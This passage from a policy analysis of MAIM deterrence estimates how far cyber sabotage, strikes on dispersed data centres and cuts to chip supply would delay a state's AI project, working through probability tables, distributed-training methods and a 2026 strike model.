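Most of this debate took place in 2025, and AI has since become much more useful to both attackers and defenders. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, agrees that publicly known cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Sulmeyer attributes this to attackers' difficulty in predicting what their operations would do, working within complex systems of classified information, and assembling enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. Sulmeyer expects AI agents, which can pursue goals with some autonomy, to make cyber operations significantly more powerful, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

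This weakens two of the critics' arguments. An attacker with plenty of expert labour can study many kinds of hardware at once, so variety offers less protection, and it can look for a new weakness while the developer is fixing the last one. It can also try more often. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would give an 89% chance that at least one worked. But attempts against the same developer aren't independent, since a defence that stops one will often stop the next. Success here also means only getting in. A state that relies on denial needs to be confident that the resulting delay will exceed its rival's lead, and more attacks give it only part of that confidence.

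The evidence on defence is more general. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who consistently reported that states are actively targeting American AI. The paper describes AI tools that help attackers find software flaws and attack faster, and others that help defenders review code and detect unusual activity. It also notes that attackers share tools and coordinate, while defenders often work alone. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had the paper independently reviewed.

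This evidence doesn't show how secure any particular laboratory is. The paper cites a World Economic Forum finding that only 37% of organisations have a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them, but that figure covers organisations of all kinds, and a company that trains frontier models is not typical. The experts' reports of targeting cover theft as well as sabotage, and a spy who can copy a model's weights can't necessarily corrupt a training run without being noticed. The proponents' description of laboratory security as lax still seems plausible for the field as a whole, but there is too little public evidence to estimate how long sabotage would delay a project.

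The balance between cyber attack and defence matters most for MAIM when a state is close to a recursion or has already begun one. The leader would then have better AI than its attacker and could use many copies of it to find security flaws and watch for intruders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this balance especially important between great powers, because their resources are fairly similar. A lead in AI could shift the balance towards the defender just when the rival most wants to attack.

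A recursion would also create new weaknesses. AIs would write enormous amounts of code with little human oversight, and Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-written code may spread flaws faster than ordinary review can catch them. Much of the work would be AI research, which a developer could restart quickly after an interruption, but it might take the developer a long time to discover that some of the results were false. Better AI could cut the two weeks of investigation in the earlier example to a day or two, but the chips would still take three weeks to repeat three weeks of training, so the developer would gain most from noticing the fault sooner.

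## Distributed compute and the number of sites an attacker must reach

An attack on data centres works only if too few chips survive to continue the project. A developer with all its chips on one campus could lose them all in a day. If the same chips are spread across forty sites and a tenth of the chips would be enough, the attacker has to disable nearly every site.

Critics of MAIM often argue that spreading compute across more sites makes sabotage harder. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that cloud computing and decentralised training are making AI less dependent on particular buildings, and so harder to disrupt with targeted strikes, but they gave no figures. Delaney later listed distributed training, which means training one model across several sites, as a way for the United States to keep racing under attack, but he noted that compute is very centralised at present. These claims can both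 be true, because developers may be able to spread out their chips but prefer not to.

### Where the chips are

The best public figures come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It reports that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, put the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also reported that China has 18% of the world's AI chips, nearly twice its share of compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. An attacker would therefore have to destroy more chips in China than in the United States to remove the same amount of compute.

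Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. But one owner can have dozens of sites, so these figures are a poor guide to how many sites an attacker would have to reach.

The site is the useful unit for counting the targets an attacker must reach. Epoch AI counts AI buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. Its database covers 99 sites, most of them American, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In November 2025, Epoch AI's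 *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's compute. Much of the increase comes from Epoch adding sites to the database, so it doesn't show that compute is becoming more concentrated.

The five largest sites, all in the United States, have 28% of the power capacity in the database. If compute is roughly proportional to power, they hold about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Destroying all five would still leave the United States with a little over 80% of its AI compute, or about six times as much as China has.

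China has less compute but keeps it at smaller sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site. Epoch AI also estimated that smugglers had brought some 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The total was therefore about 2 million, enough to fill 25 sites the size of the one in the satellite images. Few Chinese sites are that large, so the real number is probably well above 25. An American attacker might have almost as many sites to reach as a Chinese one, even though China has only a seventh of the compute.

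### Dozens of targets or hundreds?

Mazarr thinks neither country could carry out a maiming campaign because, without nuclear weapons, neither can hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland. The 2026 model of strikes on AI compute puts the number of targets at several dozen, which its developer calls conservative.

The two numbers cover different things. The strike model counts clusters of AI chips on the defender's territory and the few factories that make and package the most advanced chips. It assumes that most future compute will stay in very large clusters, and it calculates the delay from destroying different percentages of a country's compute. It also treats a campus as one target, although an attacker might have to strike several buildings there separately. Mazarr gives no breakdown, and "AI-related" could include power supply, laboratories and factories as well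 as data centres. A count of buildings would also be much higher than a count of campuses.

Epoch's figures suggest another reason for the difference. The 99 sites in its database hold a little under half of the world's AI compute. If the rest uses power at the same rate, it needs about 18 gigawatts. Epoch warns that the database may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and 18 gigawatts would fill about 180 sites of 100 megawatts each. Using the ends of Epoch's confidence interval instead of the central estimate gives a range of about 40 to 370 sites. This calculation is rough, since some of the missing sites are surely larger than 100 megawatts and many are smaller, and it covers the whole world rather than one country. Still, it shows how both numbers could be right: an attacker could reach around half of a country's compute by hitting dozens of sites, but would have to hit hundreds to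 reach nearly all of it.

That makes the last sites the hardest to reach, and reaching them may also matter most. In the strike model, extra compute brings diminishing returns to research, so each further loss does more harm than the one before. The defender would therefore benefit most from the survival of the small, obscure sites that an attacker is most likely to miss.

Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading AI laboratories. An attacker could save effort by hitting only the sites that the target laboratory uses, but outsiders often can't tell which those are. AI companies rent much of their compute, and Epoch AI found that the arrangements for any given data centre are often secret. The laboratory could also move to other companies' chips after an attack, particularly if its government ordered those companies to make room, so the attacker has to count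 those chips as part of the project from the start.

### What would survive an attack on forty sites

Suppose a country keeps its AI compute at 40 equal sites, and the attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each one. On average it disables 32 of them and leaves 8. The chance that it disables all 40 is

0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013

or about once in 7,500 attempts. At least four sites survive about 97% of the time. If four sites are enough to carry the project, the attack almost always fails, even though it destroys four fifths of the country's compute on average.

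The number of sites a project needs to keep depends partly on how much compute its rival has. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it could lose 86% of its compute and still match China. If its compute were split equally among 40 sites, it would need to keep about six. The table shows the attacker's chance of leaving the project with fewer sites than it needs.

| Chance of disabling each site | Average number of survivors | Attacker's chance of success if the project needs four sites | Attacker's chance of success if it needs six |
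|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 3% | 16% |
| 90% | 4 | 42% | 79% |
| 95% | 2 | 86% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.4 | over 99% | over 99% |

The attacker's overall chance of success rises steeply as its chance at each site goes from 80% to 95%. An attacker slightly better than expected could go from near-certain failure to probable success, and neither government would know beforehand where in this range the true per-site chance lay. The number of sites the project needs matters just as much. If it needs ten rather than four, an attacker with an 80% chance at each site succeeds 73% of the time.

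If the attacker knows of only 34 of the 40 sites, the six hidden ones survive however good its weapons are. A country that needs only six sites would then be safe from this kind of attack without defending any of them.

All these figures assume that the sites are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the attacker's chances at the next. Real sites are not independent. They may draw on the same power grid or run the same software, and five companies own most of the chips. Suppose a shared weakness gave the attacker a 50% chance of stopping every site at once and, if that failed, a separate 60% chance at each site. The overall chance of losing any particular site would still be 80%, but the country would lose all 40 sites at least half the time, instead of once in 7,500.

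Dependence can also help the defender. A defence that works at one site will probably work at others of the same design, and an attack that fails early may fail everywhere. In the extreme case, where an attack succeeds at all 40 sites or at none, it has an 80% chance of success. In the earlier illustration of a state deciding whether to race, sabotage had to eliminate the lead at least 69% of the time when the other damage was small. If losing the sites means losing the lead, an attack on 40 fully dependent sites would meet that threshold, while an attack on 40 independent sites would fall far short. Dispersal therefore protects a project much better if the sites differ in more than location.

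### Training one model across many sites

Surviving sites are of limited use if they can't work together. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data, and calculates how to adjust the weights. At the end of every step, the groups exchange and average these adjustments so that all the copies stay identical. A large run has many steps, and the chips wait whenever the exchange takes longer than expected.

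A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, produces 200 gigabytes of adjustments per training step. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second takes 16 seconds to send them. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips are working only 38% of the time. Inside a data centre, much faster connections make the wait negligible.

One solution is to exchange less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues of Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains its own copy for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. The fraction of time the chips spend working is then

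working time = (steps between exchanges × time per step) ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step + time per exchange)

With 500 steps between exchanges, the example above goes from 38% to 99.7%. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may be slightly worse than one from ordinary training. In the original experiments, eight groups communicated 500 times less and matched ordinary training, but the models were small. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) tested the method on models of up to 10 billion weights. Using more groups made the results worse, but less so for larger models. This is encouraging for training large models this way, although frontier models are much larger than those tested.

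Several projects have gone beyond laboratory tests. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on chips spread over three continents. The chips were busy 83% to 96% of the time. In 2025 the company used scattered chips to further train a 32-billion-weight model by trial and error, which lets sites generate attempts separately and exchange data less often. Participants in Covenant-72B (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model from scratch over the internet, using about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of data.

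By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six operations per weight for each token, or about 5 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) puts most of that year's Claude models below 10²⁶ operations, a limit about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's total. Training over the internet works, but nobody has publicly done it at close to frontier scale.

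A wealthy state could connect its sites with a private network instead of the public internet. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, using its own fast network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across about two dozen sites, linked by thousands of kilometres of fibre. This seems a more realistic model for a government project than a network of volunteers. Such a project would be harder to destroy than a single campus, but each site would need about 400 megawatts, more than twice the average in Epoch's database, so the project would be no easier to hide.

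Spreading a training run over more sites protects it only if the run can continue when sites drop out. If ten sites train a model together and the run needs all of them, an attacker has to stop only one. Even if each site independently had an 80% chance of surviving, all ten would survive only 11% of the time. Training methods that communicate rarely are better suited to continuing after a loss, because each site works alone for long periods. Douillard and colleagues found that their low-communication method still worked well when some groups of chips became unavailable during training.

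The loss of efficiency from scattering a training run looks tolerable. If a scattered run wastes 10% of its time waiting and needs 10% more training to reach the same quality, a three-month run takes about three weeks longer. A developer in peacetime would rather avoid that delay, but a government with a six-month lead would probably accept it if it expected missile strikes. The surviving sites would also have to do the work of those that were lost. A three-month run that keeps only a tenth of its chips takes two and a half years, unless the developer finds more chips or settles for a smaller model.

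### Research is easier to divide

A single large training run is the hardest part of AI development to spread across sites. In the intelligence recursion, the main concern of MAIM, AIs would mostly do other work, such as reading results, writing code, and proposing and running experiments. Each copy of a finished model needs only enough chips to hold the weights and run the model. Copies at different sites can share what they learn as text and code, which are far smaller than the 200 gigabytes in the example above. Ten sites with no fast connection between them could therefore run nearly as many AI researchers as one site with the same total number of chips.

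Experiments can also be spread across sites, because most are much smaller than the final training run and don't depend on one another from minute to minute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments rather than on the final training runs of the models it released. A laboratory that lost its largest sites could continue much of its experimental work at smaller ones.

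Splitting AI research across many sites would hinder some of it. Methods that work in a small model sometimes fail in a large one, so researchers have to test the promising ones at close to full size. AIs doing the research would also eventually have to train their successors, which would again require a large training run. If recursive self-improvement alternates between months of research that can be divided among sites and weeks of concentrated training, an attacker could do the most harm by striking during the training. The attacker would need to know when the training was happening, but the two phases may look much the same from outside because both keep the chips busy.

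A state that disperses its AI researchers to protect them from missiles also keeps the model weights in more places, which gives spies more opportunities to steal them. It would have to secure every site that holds a copy.

### How small could a sufficient project be?

The number of sites a project needs to reach a given capability falls as better methods reduce the number of chips required. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 40 sites today would take about seven next year and about one the year after. An attack that would stop the project this year might leave more than enough compute for the same result two years later.

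In *Measuring model capabilities*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan said public estimates had typically been too high.

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100-equivalents three months if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a fairly typical rate. In the newest data centres, that many would need roughly 30 megawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) described a 100-megawatt site as "large, but no longer frontier-training scale". By this calculation, such a site could finish the same run in about four weeks, and the Chinese site that Cottier and Bye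 studied could finish it in about five.

A 30-megawatt site could be hard to find, which is a problem for proponents of MAIM. Epoch expects to miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and the site's chips would be only about 0.2% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. China might have a particular advantage in hiding such a site. If smugglers really supplied a third of its compute, foreign governments may know less about where those chips are.

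But a training run is only the last stage of a project. The developer must first discover the methods that make such a small run sufficient, and Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory that already knows the methods can repeat them with little compute at a hidden site, while one that has to find the next set needs chips for thousands of experiments. This difference favours the leader after an attack, since it keeps everything its researchers have learned, and also favours a spy who has stolen the methods.

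Small projects may also gain less from new methods than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traced much of the measured improvement to changes whose benefits increase with scale. If so, a sixfold gain for a laboratory with a huge cluster could be considerably smaller for one with a few thousand chips. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence will require, so a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for today's capabilities is little help in predicting when superintelligence will fit into a handful of sites.

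### The proponents' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja hold that frontier development still depends on huge, expensive data centres, and the growth of the largest sites supports their claim. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. Companies would be unlikely to keep building such large sites if scattered ones were just as good. However, they are choosing what is cheapest and fastest in peacetime, which is weak evidence about what a government could do if it expected an attack and was willing to accept some inefficiency.

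Large sites are visible. Epoch found its 99 mostly through public documents, company statements and commercial satellite images, and an intelligence agency would presumably find more. Cottier and Bye could tell that some buildings at the Chinese site were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips, because they had too little cooling equipment. But an attacker that wants fewer than four of 40 sites to survive must be sure that no others exist, which is harder than confirming that a known site holds AI chips.

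The reply is more convincing for a recursion than for a training run. A state that runs AI researchers gets more research from more chips, so a small hidden project would fall behind an undamaged rival with ten times the compute, even if it could train an excellent model. Hendrycks and Khoja can therefore accept that 30 megawatts is enough for a frontier model and still argue that a bid for dominance needs more. Their argument is weaker if the rival is damaged too, because if attacks destroyed most of the large sites on both sides, the state with more compute in small or hidden sites could take the lead.

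A state that fears sabotage has good reason to prepare early to disperse its compute, unless states agree to keep compute centralised, as the commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested. Delaney includes investment in distributed training among the policies that would suit people who prefer an American race over MAIM. Mazarr recommends dispersing and concealing AI infrastructure for the opposite reason, to make a first strike less tempting and the competition calmer. A rival that saw chips being moved could not easily tell which purpose the move served.

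## Rebuilding after an attack on compute

A country that loses most of its AI chips still has more on order. If the attack spares the chip factories, new data centres keep opening, and in a growing industry each year adds more compute than the year before. Destroying 90% of a country's chips may therefore delay its AI development much less than one might expect.

Suppose a country's compute doubles every year. If it has 1 unit now, it expects 2 units in a year and 4 in two years. An attack then destroys 90% of its chips, but new ones keep arriving on schedule. From then on the country is always 0.9 units short of its plan, so it has 1.1 units after a year and 3.1 after two. It gets back to its old level in about 11 months, and it reaches four times that level about 3.5 months late. In general,

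delay = doubling time × log₂(1 + share destroyed ÷ compute needed)

where the compute needed is a multiple of what the country had before the attack.

If the country also permanently loses 90% of its new supply, it then has a tenth of the compute it planned to have at every date. It reaches every later level of compute about 3.3 years late, because compute takes that long to grow tenfold. The table also includes an attack that cuts only the new supply.

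| Compute needed (before the attack = 1) | Delay if 90% of chips are lost | Delay if 90% of new supply is lost | Delay if both are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 months | none | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 3.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 | 2 months | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |

The more compute a project still needs, the less it is delayed by losing its current chips, which are a smaller part of the eventual total, and the more it is delayed by losing its supply of new ones. A project that already has all the chips it needs loses nothing when the factories stop. The yearly doubling is only an illustration. If compute doubled every two years, every delay in the table would be twice as long.

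*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses a proposed treaty between the United States and China. Each country would be able to destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the treaty. The essay argues that this ability would not be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories could quickly rebuild. A country that had also copied its weights and algorithms to safety before the attack would start well ahead in the race to rebuild.

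### The strike model

The 2026 strike model does a similar calculation using forecasts instead of round numbers. Its developer described it in a paper and a shorter essay. Delaney mentored the developer, and Abecassis and Khoja, who disagree about MAIM, both commented on the work. The model works in four steps.

1. It sets a target, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI with some dangerous capability. One target is a superhuman AI researcher and another is superintelligence.
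2. It forecasts how much compute each country will have. The growth of the world total comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*. China starts with about 14% of that total and has only 9% by the time of the attack, because the developer expects tighter limits on its chip imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres.
3. It estimates how quickly algorithms improve, using the AI Futures Project's model of software progress. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and increasingly to run AIs that design experiments, so a country with fewer chips also finds new methods more slowly.
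4. It subtracts the compute that an attack would destroy and works out how much later the country reaches the target.

The developer varied the share of a country's compute that the attack destroys and whether it also hits chip production. Other versions test whether continued attacks would help the attacker and whether the defender could recover by giving its surviving compute to one laboratory.

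| Attack | What it destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centres | 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on production | Probably more than 90% of new compute, for years | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in development |
| Medium | Existing compute and production together | A similar peak delay that fades more slowly |
| Maximal | The same, plus 90% of the new compute that arrives each month | The longest delay |

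The peak delay is the longest delay an attack could cause across all possible attack dates. Attacking chip production works best early, when the country has yet to receive most of the chips it will need. By the time anyone has evidence of dangerous AI, most of those chips are already in place (the top row of the earlier table). A medium strike avoids this problem because once the existing chips are gone, the country depends on new ones again, so losing the factories sets it back even late in development.

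In a maximal strike, the attacker keeps hitting data centres as they open. If the factories can make only a tenth of the planned chips and the attacker destroys 90% of those, about 1% of the planned supply survives. With compute doubling every year, the rival would reach each later level of compute about six and a half years late. The attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear-armed country month after month to achieve this.

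The developer suggests assuming that strikes on compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack during the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years or less. Some cases fall outside the rough range. Cutting the leading laboratory's present and future compute by 90%, combined with an attack on production, caused a delay of about 7.5 years if it happened early, but the delay fell towards six months as the attack came closer to the end of training.

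The developer calls this "delay, not denial" and concludes that states could not rely on strikes to maintain a permanent stalemate. But a strike only has to delay the leader by more than its lead. Any delay of one to five years would be enough to overcome a six-month American lead, provided that the United States did not retaliate. A single attack on data centres might not cause enough delay, since it has so little effect in the model, and a last-minute attack might only just cancel the lead.

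The United States would probably hit back, though. The developer expects a proportional counterstrike, which would leave China further behind than before the attack.

### Research with a tenth of the compute

Losing 90% of its compute would make a country's AI research about six times slower, rather than ten, according to a calculation that uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model. The calculation gives an 80% chance that the slowdown is between 3.5 and 8 times. It compares a developer that never replaces the lost compute with one whose compute stays at the original level.

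Part of the reason is that extra compute has diminishing returns in research. With a tenth of the compute, researchers might make a quarter as much progress on new methods. However, a developer with fewer chips also needs better methods to reach the same capability, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The calculation combines the two effects as

slowdown = k^(1/(1 + β)) × 10^(β/(1 + β))

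where k is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If k is 4 and β is 1, the slowdown is the square root of 4 × 10, or about 6.3. If improvements never got harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown would be only 4. If they got harder extremely fast, it would approach 10.

A recursion that would have taken six months with the original compute would take three years at a sixth of the speed, so the attack would delay it by two and a half years. The 80% range gives delays from 15 months to three and a half years. Forethought cites a similar estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The two estimates are not independent, since both come from the same family of models.

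A tenfold loss is also hard to represent correctly in a model of AI progress, because destroying chips does not erase what they have already produced. A developer that keeps a copy of its best weights can go on improving them. Many models multiply all the compute a developer has ever spent on training by the current efficiency of its software. An analyst who cuts that total by 90% treats most of the past training as if it had never happened, and so overstates the delay. Leaving the total alone has the opposite fault. Every new algorithm then seems to improve old training runs for free, and the analyst understates the delay. The modified version avoids both errors by adding up training as it happens:

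capability gained each month = training compute used that month × software efficiency at the time

An attack slows the monthly gains but leaves the earlier ones in place. The AI Futures Project's original model multiplies the two totals, and the strike model may have the same problem because it uses the original's account of software progress. The modified version is also biased, because it assumes that a developer can always build on its last model. Some advances may require starting from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips.

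The damage also depends on whether humans or AIs do the research. By one rough estimate, a developer left with a fifth of its compute would improve its algorithms 2.2 times more slowly if its researchers were human, and about 3.5 times more slowly if they were AIs. Human researchers can still plan experiments after losing a data centre, whereas AI researchers need chips to think as well as to experiment. A state in the middle of a recursion would therefore slow down more after losing a given share of its chips than a state that still relies on people. But it may also have only months of work left, in which case even a large slowdown could cause only a short delay.

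### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

After an attack, a government could take over the AI compute that its leading laboratory does not already use. In one version of the strike model, the state gives the laboratory 90% of its surviving compute and 90% of any compute added later, and the laboratory uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

Suppose a laboratory has a quarter of the country's compute, and an attack destroys 90% of the country's chips, including 90% of the laboratory's. The laboratory is left with 2.5% of the old national total. If the state then raises its share to nine tenths of the surviving chips, it has 9% of the old total, so its compute has fallen by 64% instead of 90%.

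The laboratory could also stop serving customers. At the start of the strike model, customers use 37% of the leading laboratory's most advanced compute, leaving 63% for research, or just under 16% of the national total. If the laboratory now devoted all of its 9% of the national total to research, it would have 57% as much research compute as before the attack.

| National compute destroyed | Research compute left if the state does nothing | If the state gives the laboratory 90% of what survives | If the laboratory also drops its customers |
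|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 180% | 286% |
| 70% | 30% | 108% | 171% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% | 57% |
| 95% | 5% | 18% | 29% |

An attack that destroyed 70% of the country's chips would leave this laboratory slightly better off than before, even if it kept its customers.

The effect on the delay is just as large. If the country also loses 90% of its new supply, the laboratory would reach each later level 3.3 years late without the state's help. If the state gave it nine tenths of the country's chips, the delay would fall to about 18 months, or about 10 months if the laboratory also stopped serving customers. The gain from dropping customers shrinks over time, because in the strike model they later use only about 9% of the laboratory's compute.

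These calculations favour the defender, because a state can gather its compute only once. If the laboratory already had 60% of the national total, the same policy would increase its share by half at most, compared with a factor of 3.6 for a laboratory that had a quarter. The developer expects fear of falling behind to push governments towards both nationalisation and strikes. A government that understands the stakes may therefore have centralised its compute before anyone attacks, leaving it no reserve. If a government is determined to race, its progress after an attack should be compared with what it could have achieved with centralised compute and no attack. By that measure, the attack still delays it by the full 3.3 years.

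Centralisation would also be harder in practice than in the model, where it happens in the same month as the attack. The government would need legal authority to take the chips. Engineers would have to adapt the laboratory's software to different kinds of hardware and get many separate sites to work together. The rest of the economy would lose most of the AI services it relied on, possibly during a war. The government might well accept all this, but these difficulties would add to the damage from the attack, and in the earlier model of deterrence that damage gives a state a reason not to race.

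### Money, parts and electricity

In the strike model, the attacked country keeps building at its original pace. The model's developer admits that a real attack would make investors and insurers reluctant to back billion-dollar buildings that a rival might bomb. The results therefore describe a country whose government pays whatever is needed to stay on schedule. That would have been a very large commitment in 2026, when four American companies alone planned to spend $650 billion.

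If money fell short, the delay would be much longer. Suppose again that compute doubles every year and that an attack destroys 90% of it, but that the country can now afford only half of the new chips it had planned to buy. It takes about 18 months to return to its old level, and it reaches four times that level about 14 months late, compared with 3.5 months if it could buy all the chips. A loss of investor confidence could delay the project more than the destruction of the chips.

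Money may not be enough to rebuild either. According to Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), a summary of a white paper written with the financial firm Marex, markets have been pricing in the capacity developers announce instead of what they deliver. Some of the announced capacity may arrive years late or never. Slow grid connections or shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment could also delay rebuilding.

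SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, disputes the significance of the reported delays. It thinks the market has far too many early-stage projects, which landowners and developers announce based on preliminary power estimates, often before they have financing or have ordered equipment. Large users' pending requests to connect to the American grid exceed a terawatt, and most are highly speculative. SemiAnalysis never expected those projects to open in 2026 and puts them in 2028 or later. If it is right, a large share of the "delayed" data centres were never going to open on time, and the delays are weak evidence of how fast a serious builder can work.

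Even real shortages would slow the country down with or without an attack, so they can't simply be added to the delay an attack causes. The opening calculation assumes that the country finishes the data centres it had already planned but never replaces the ones it lost. Shortages would still lengthen the delay from any given loss by slowing the growth of compute, and they would make it very hard to catch up by building faster than planned. A country that had to replace transformers and memory chips during a global shortage might recover later than the strike model predicts.

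AI could also speed up rebuilding. Forethought imagines a later stage in which AI-controlled robots do much of a country's industrial work. These robots could quickly build new chip factories to supply new data centres. An attacker would then have to destroy most of the country's industry to keep it from recovering. No country is near that stage in 2026, but a recursion might bring it closer at around the time when states would be most likely to consider an attack.

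The strike model leaves out attacks on other industries. Damaging those as well could cause a longer delay, but it would do more harm to civilians and be harder to present as a limited action against one dangerous project. The developer thinks that states trying to maintain a stalemate by force would have to either widen their attacks beyond compute or find milder forms of sabotage that worked better.

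### If AI research does not accelerate itself

The limited effect of late strikes depends on the strike model's assumption that AIs doing AI research find better algorithms so quickly that a country can reach superintelligence even with a small fraction of its chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* breaks this assumption into three factors: how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, whether progress then accelerates or slows down, and how far software can improve before it reaches fundamental limits.

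Whether progress accelerates depends on a quantity called r, the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. It is lower if good ideas run out quickly, or if many researchers working at once get in each other's way. When r is above 1, each improvement in the AI researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next one. With a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes

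2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about four, three and two months, so software becomes sixteen times more efficient in about 15 months. If r is 0.5, the same four doublings take 6, 12, 24 and 48 months, or seven and a half years in total.

If r is high, a country that lost most of its chips could still finish with the rest, though it would take longer. If r is low, it could not get far without a growing supply of new chips, and an attack on production might hold it back for many years. A low r would help the case for MAIM less than it might seem, however, because a recursion would also be much slower. A six-month lead would then be less likely to turn into lasting dominance, and rivals would have less reason to risk a war over it.

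The AI Futures Project's model illustrates how much growth in the compute supply can matter even before AIs take over the research. With one set of parameters, it predicts that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. If compute for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, even with no chips destroyed. The result is very sensitive to when growth stops, and the case is extreme because it assumes that growth never resumes.

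### Blocking the supply of new chips

Hendrycks and Khoja rest part of their case on this dependence. They expect that a powerful state could cut off its rival's supply of advanced chips for months or years. They do not say how long it would take to rebuild data centres, but without new chips a country could not refill them. The strike model partly supports them, because hitting production was far more effective in it than hitting data centres alone.

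A blockade on chip deliveries causes a much longer delay if it lasts years rather than months. Suppose a country keeps its existing chips but receives no new ones during the blockade, and deliveries then return to the originally planned level without making up for the missed chips. The country would reach four times its pre-blockade compute less than two months late after a six-month blockade, about four months late after a one-year blockade, and about ten months late after a two-year blockade. A six-month delay would require a blockade of about 17 months.

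This assumption favors the defender, because factories that had stopped expanding for a year could not immediately produce as much as they would have after another year's growth. If the industry instead resumed from where it left off, the delay would be as long as the blockade. The delay could be longer if the attacker destroyed factories, because the owners would have to replace them before resuming production.

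A government could also respond to a blockade by centralising its compute. The laboratory in the earlier example would go from a quarter of national compute to 90% at once. Without the blockade, its compute would have doubled every year and taken about 22 months to reach that amount, so any shorter blockade would leave it with more compute than it would otherwise have had. The strike model's developer warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might only frighten Washington into giving its leading laboratory more compute than before. Again, the argument fails if Washington would have centralised anyway.

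China would also lose some of its own supply, because it depends heavily on legal and smuggled imports of chips designed by the American company Nvidia. The size of the loss would depend on how many chips it can make at home. Suppose the United States has seven times as much compute as China, both countries' compute would have doubled every year without the attack, and the attack cuts American supply by 90%. After three years, the ratio is still seven to one if Chinese supply also falls by 90%, but shrinks to about two to one if Chinese supply falls by only a third. Smuggled chips alone made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, so China would probably lose more than a third of its supply. The United States might also attack Chinese factories in return.

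The United States can reduce China's supply much more easily by tightening its export controls. China has a comparable tool in its dominance of rare earths and other critical minerals, but the strike model's developer thinks American companies could find substitutes more easily, partly by importing from Australia and Canada. The supply chain's fragility therefore helps the United States more than it helps China, even though China is behind and so has more reason to slow its rival down.

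## Hardened and defended sites

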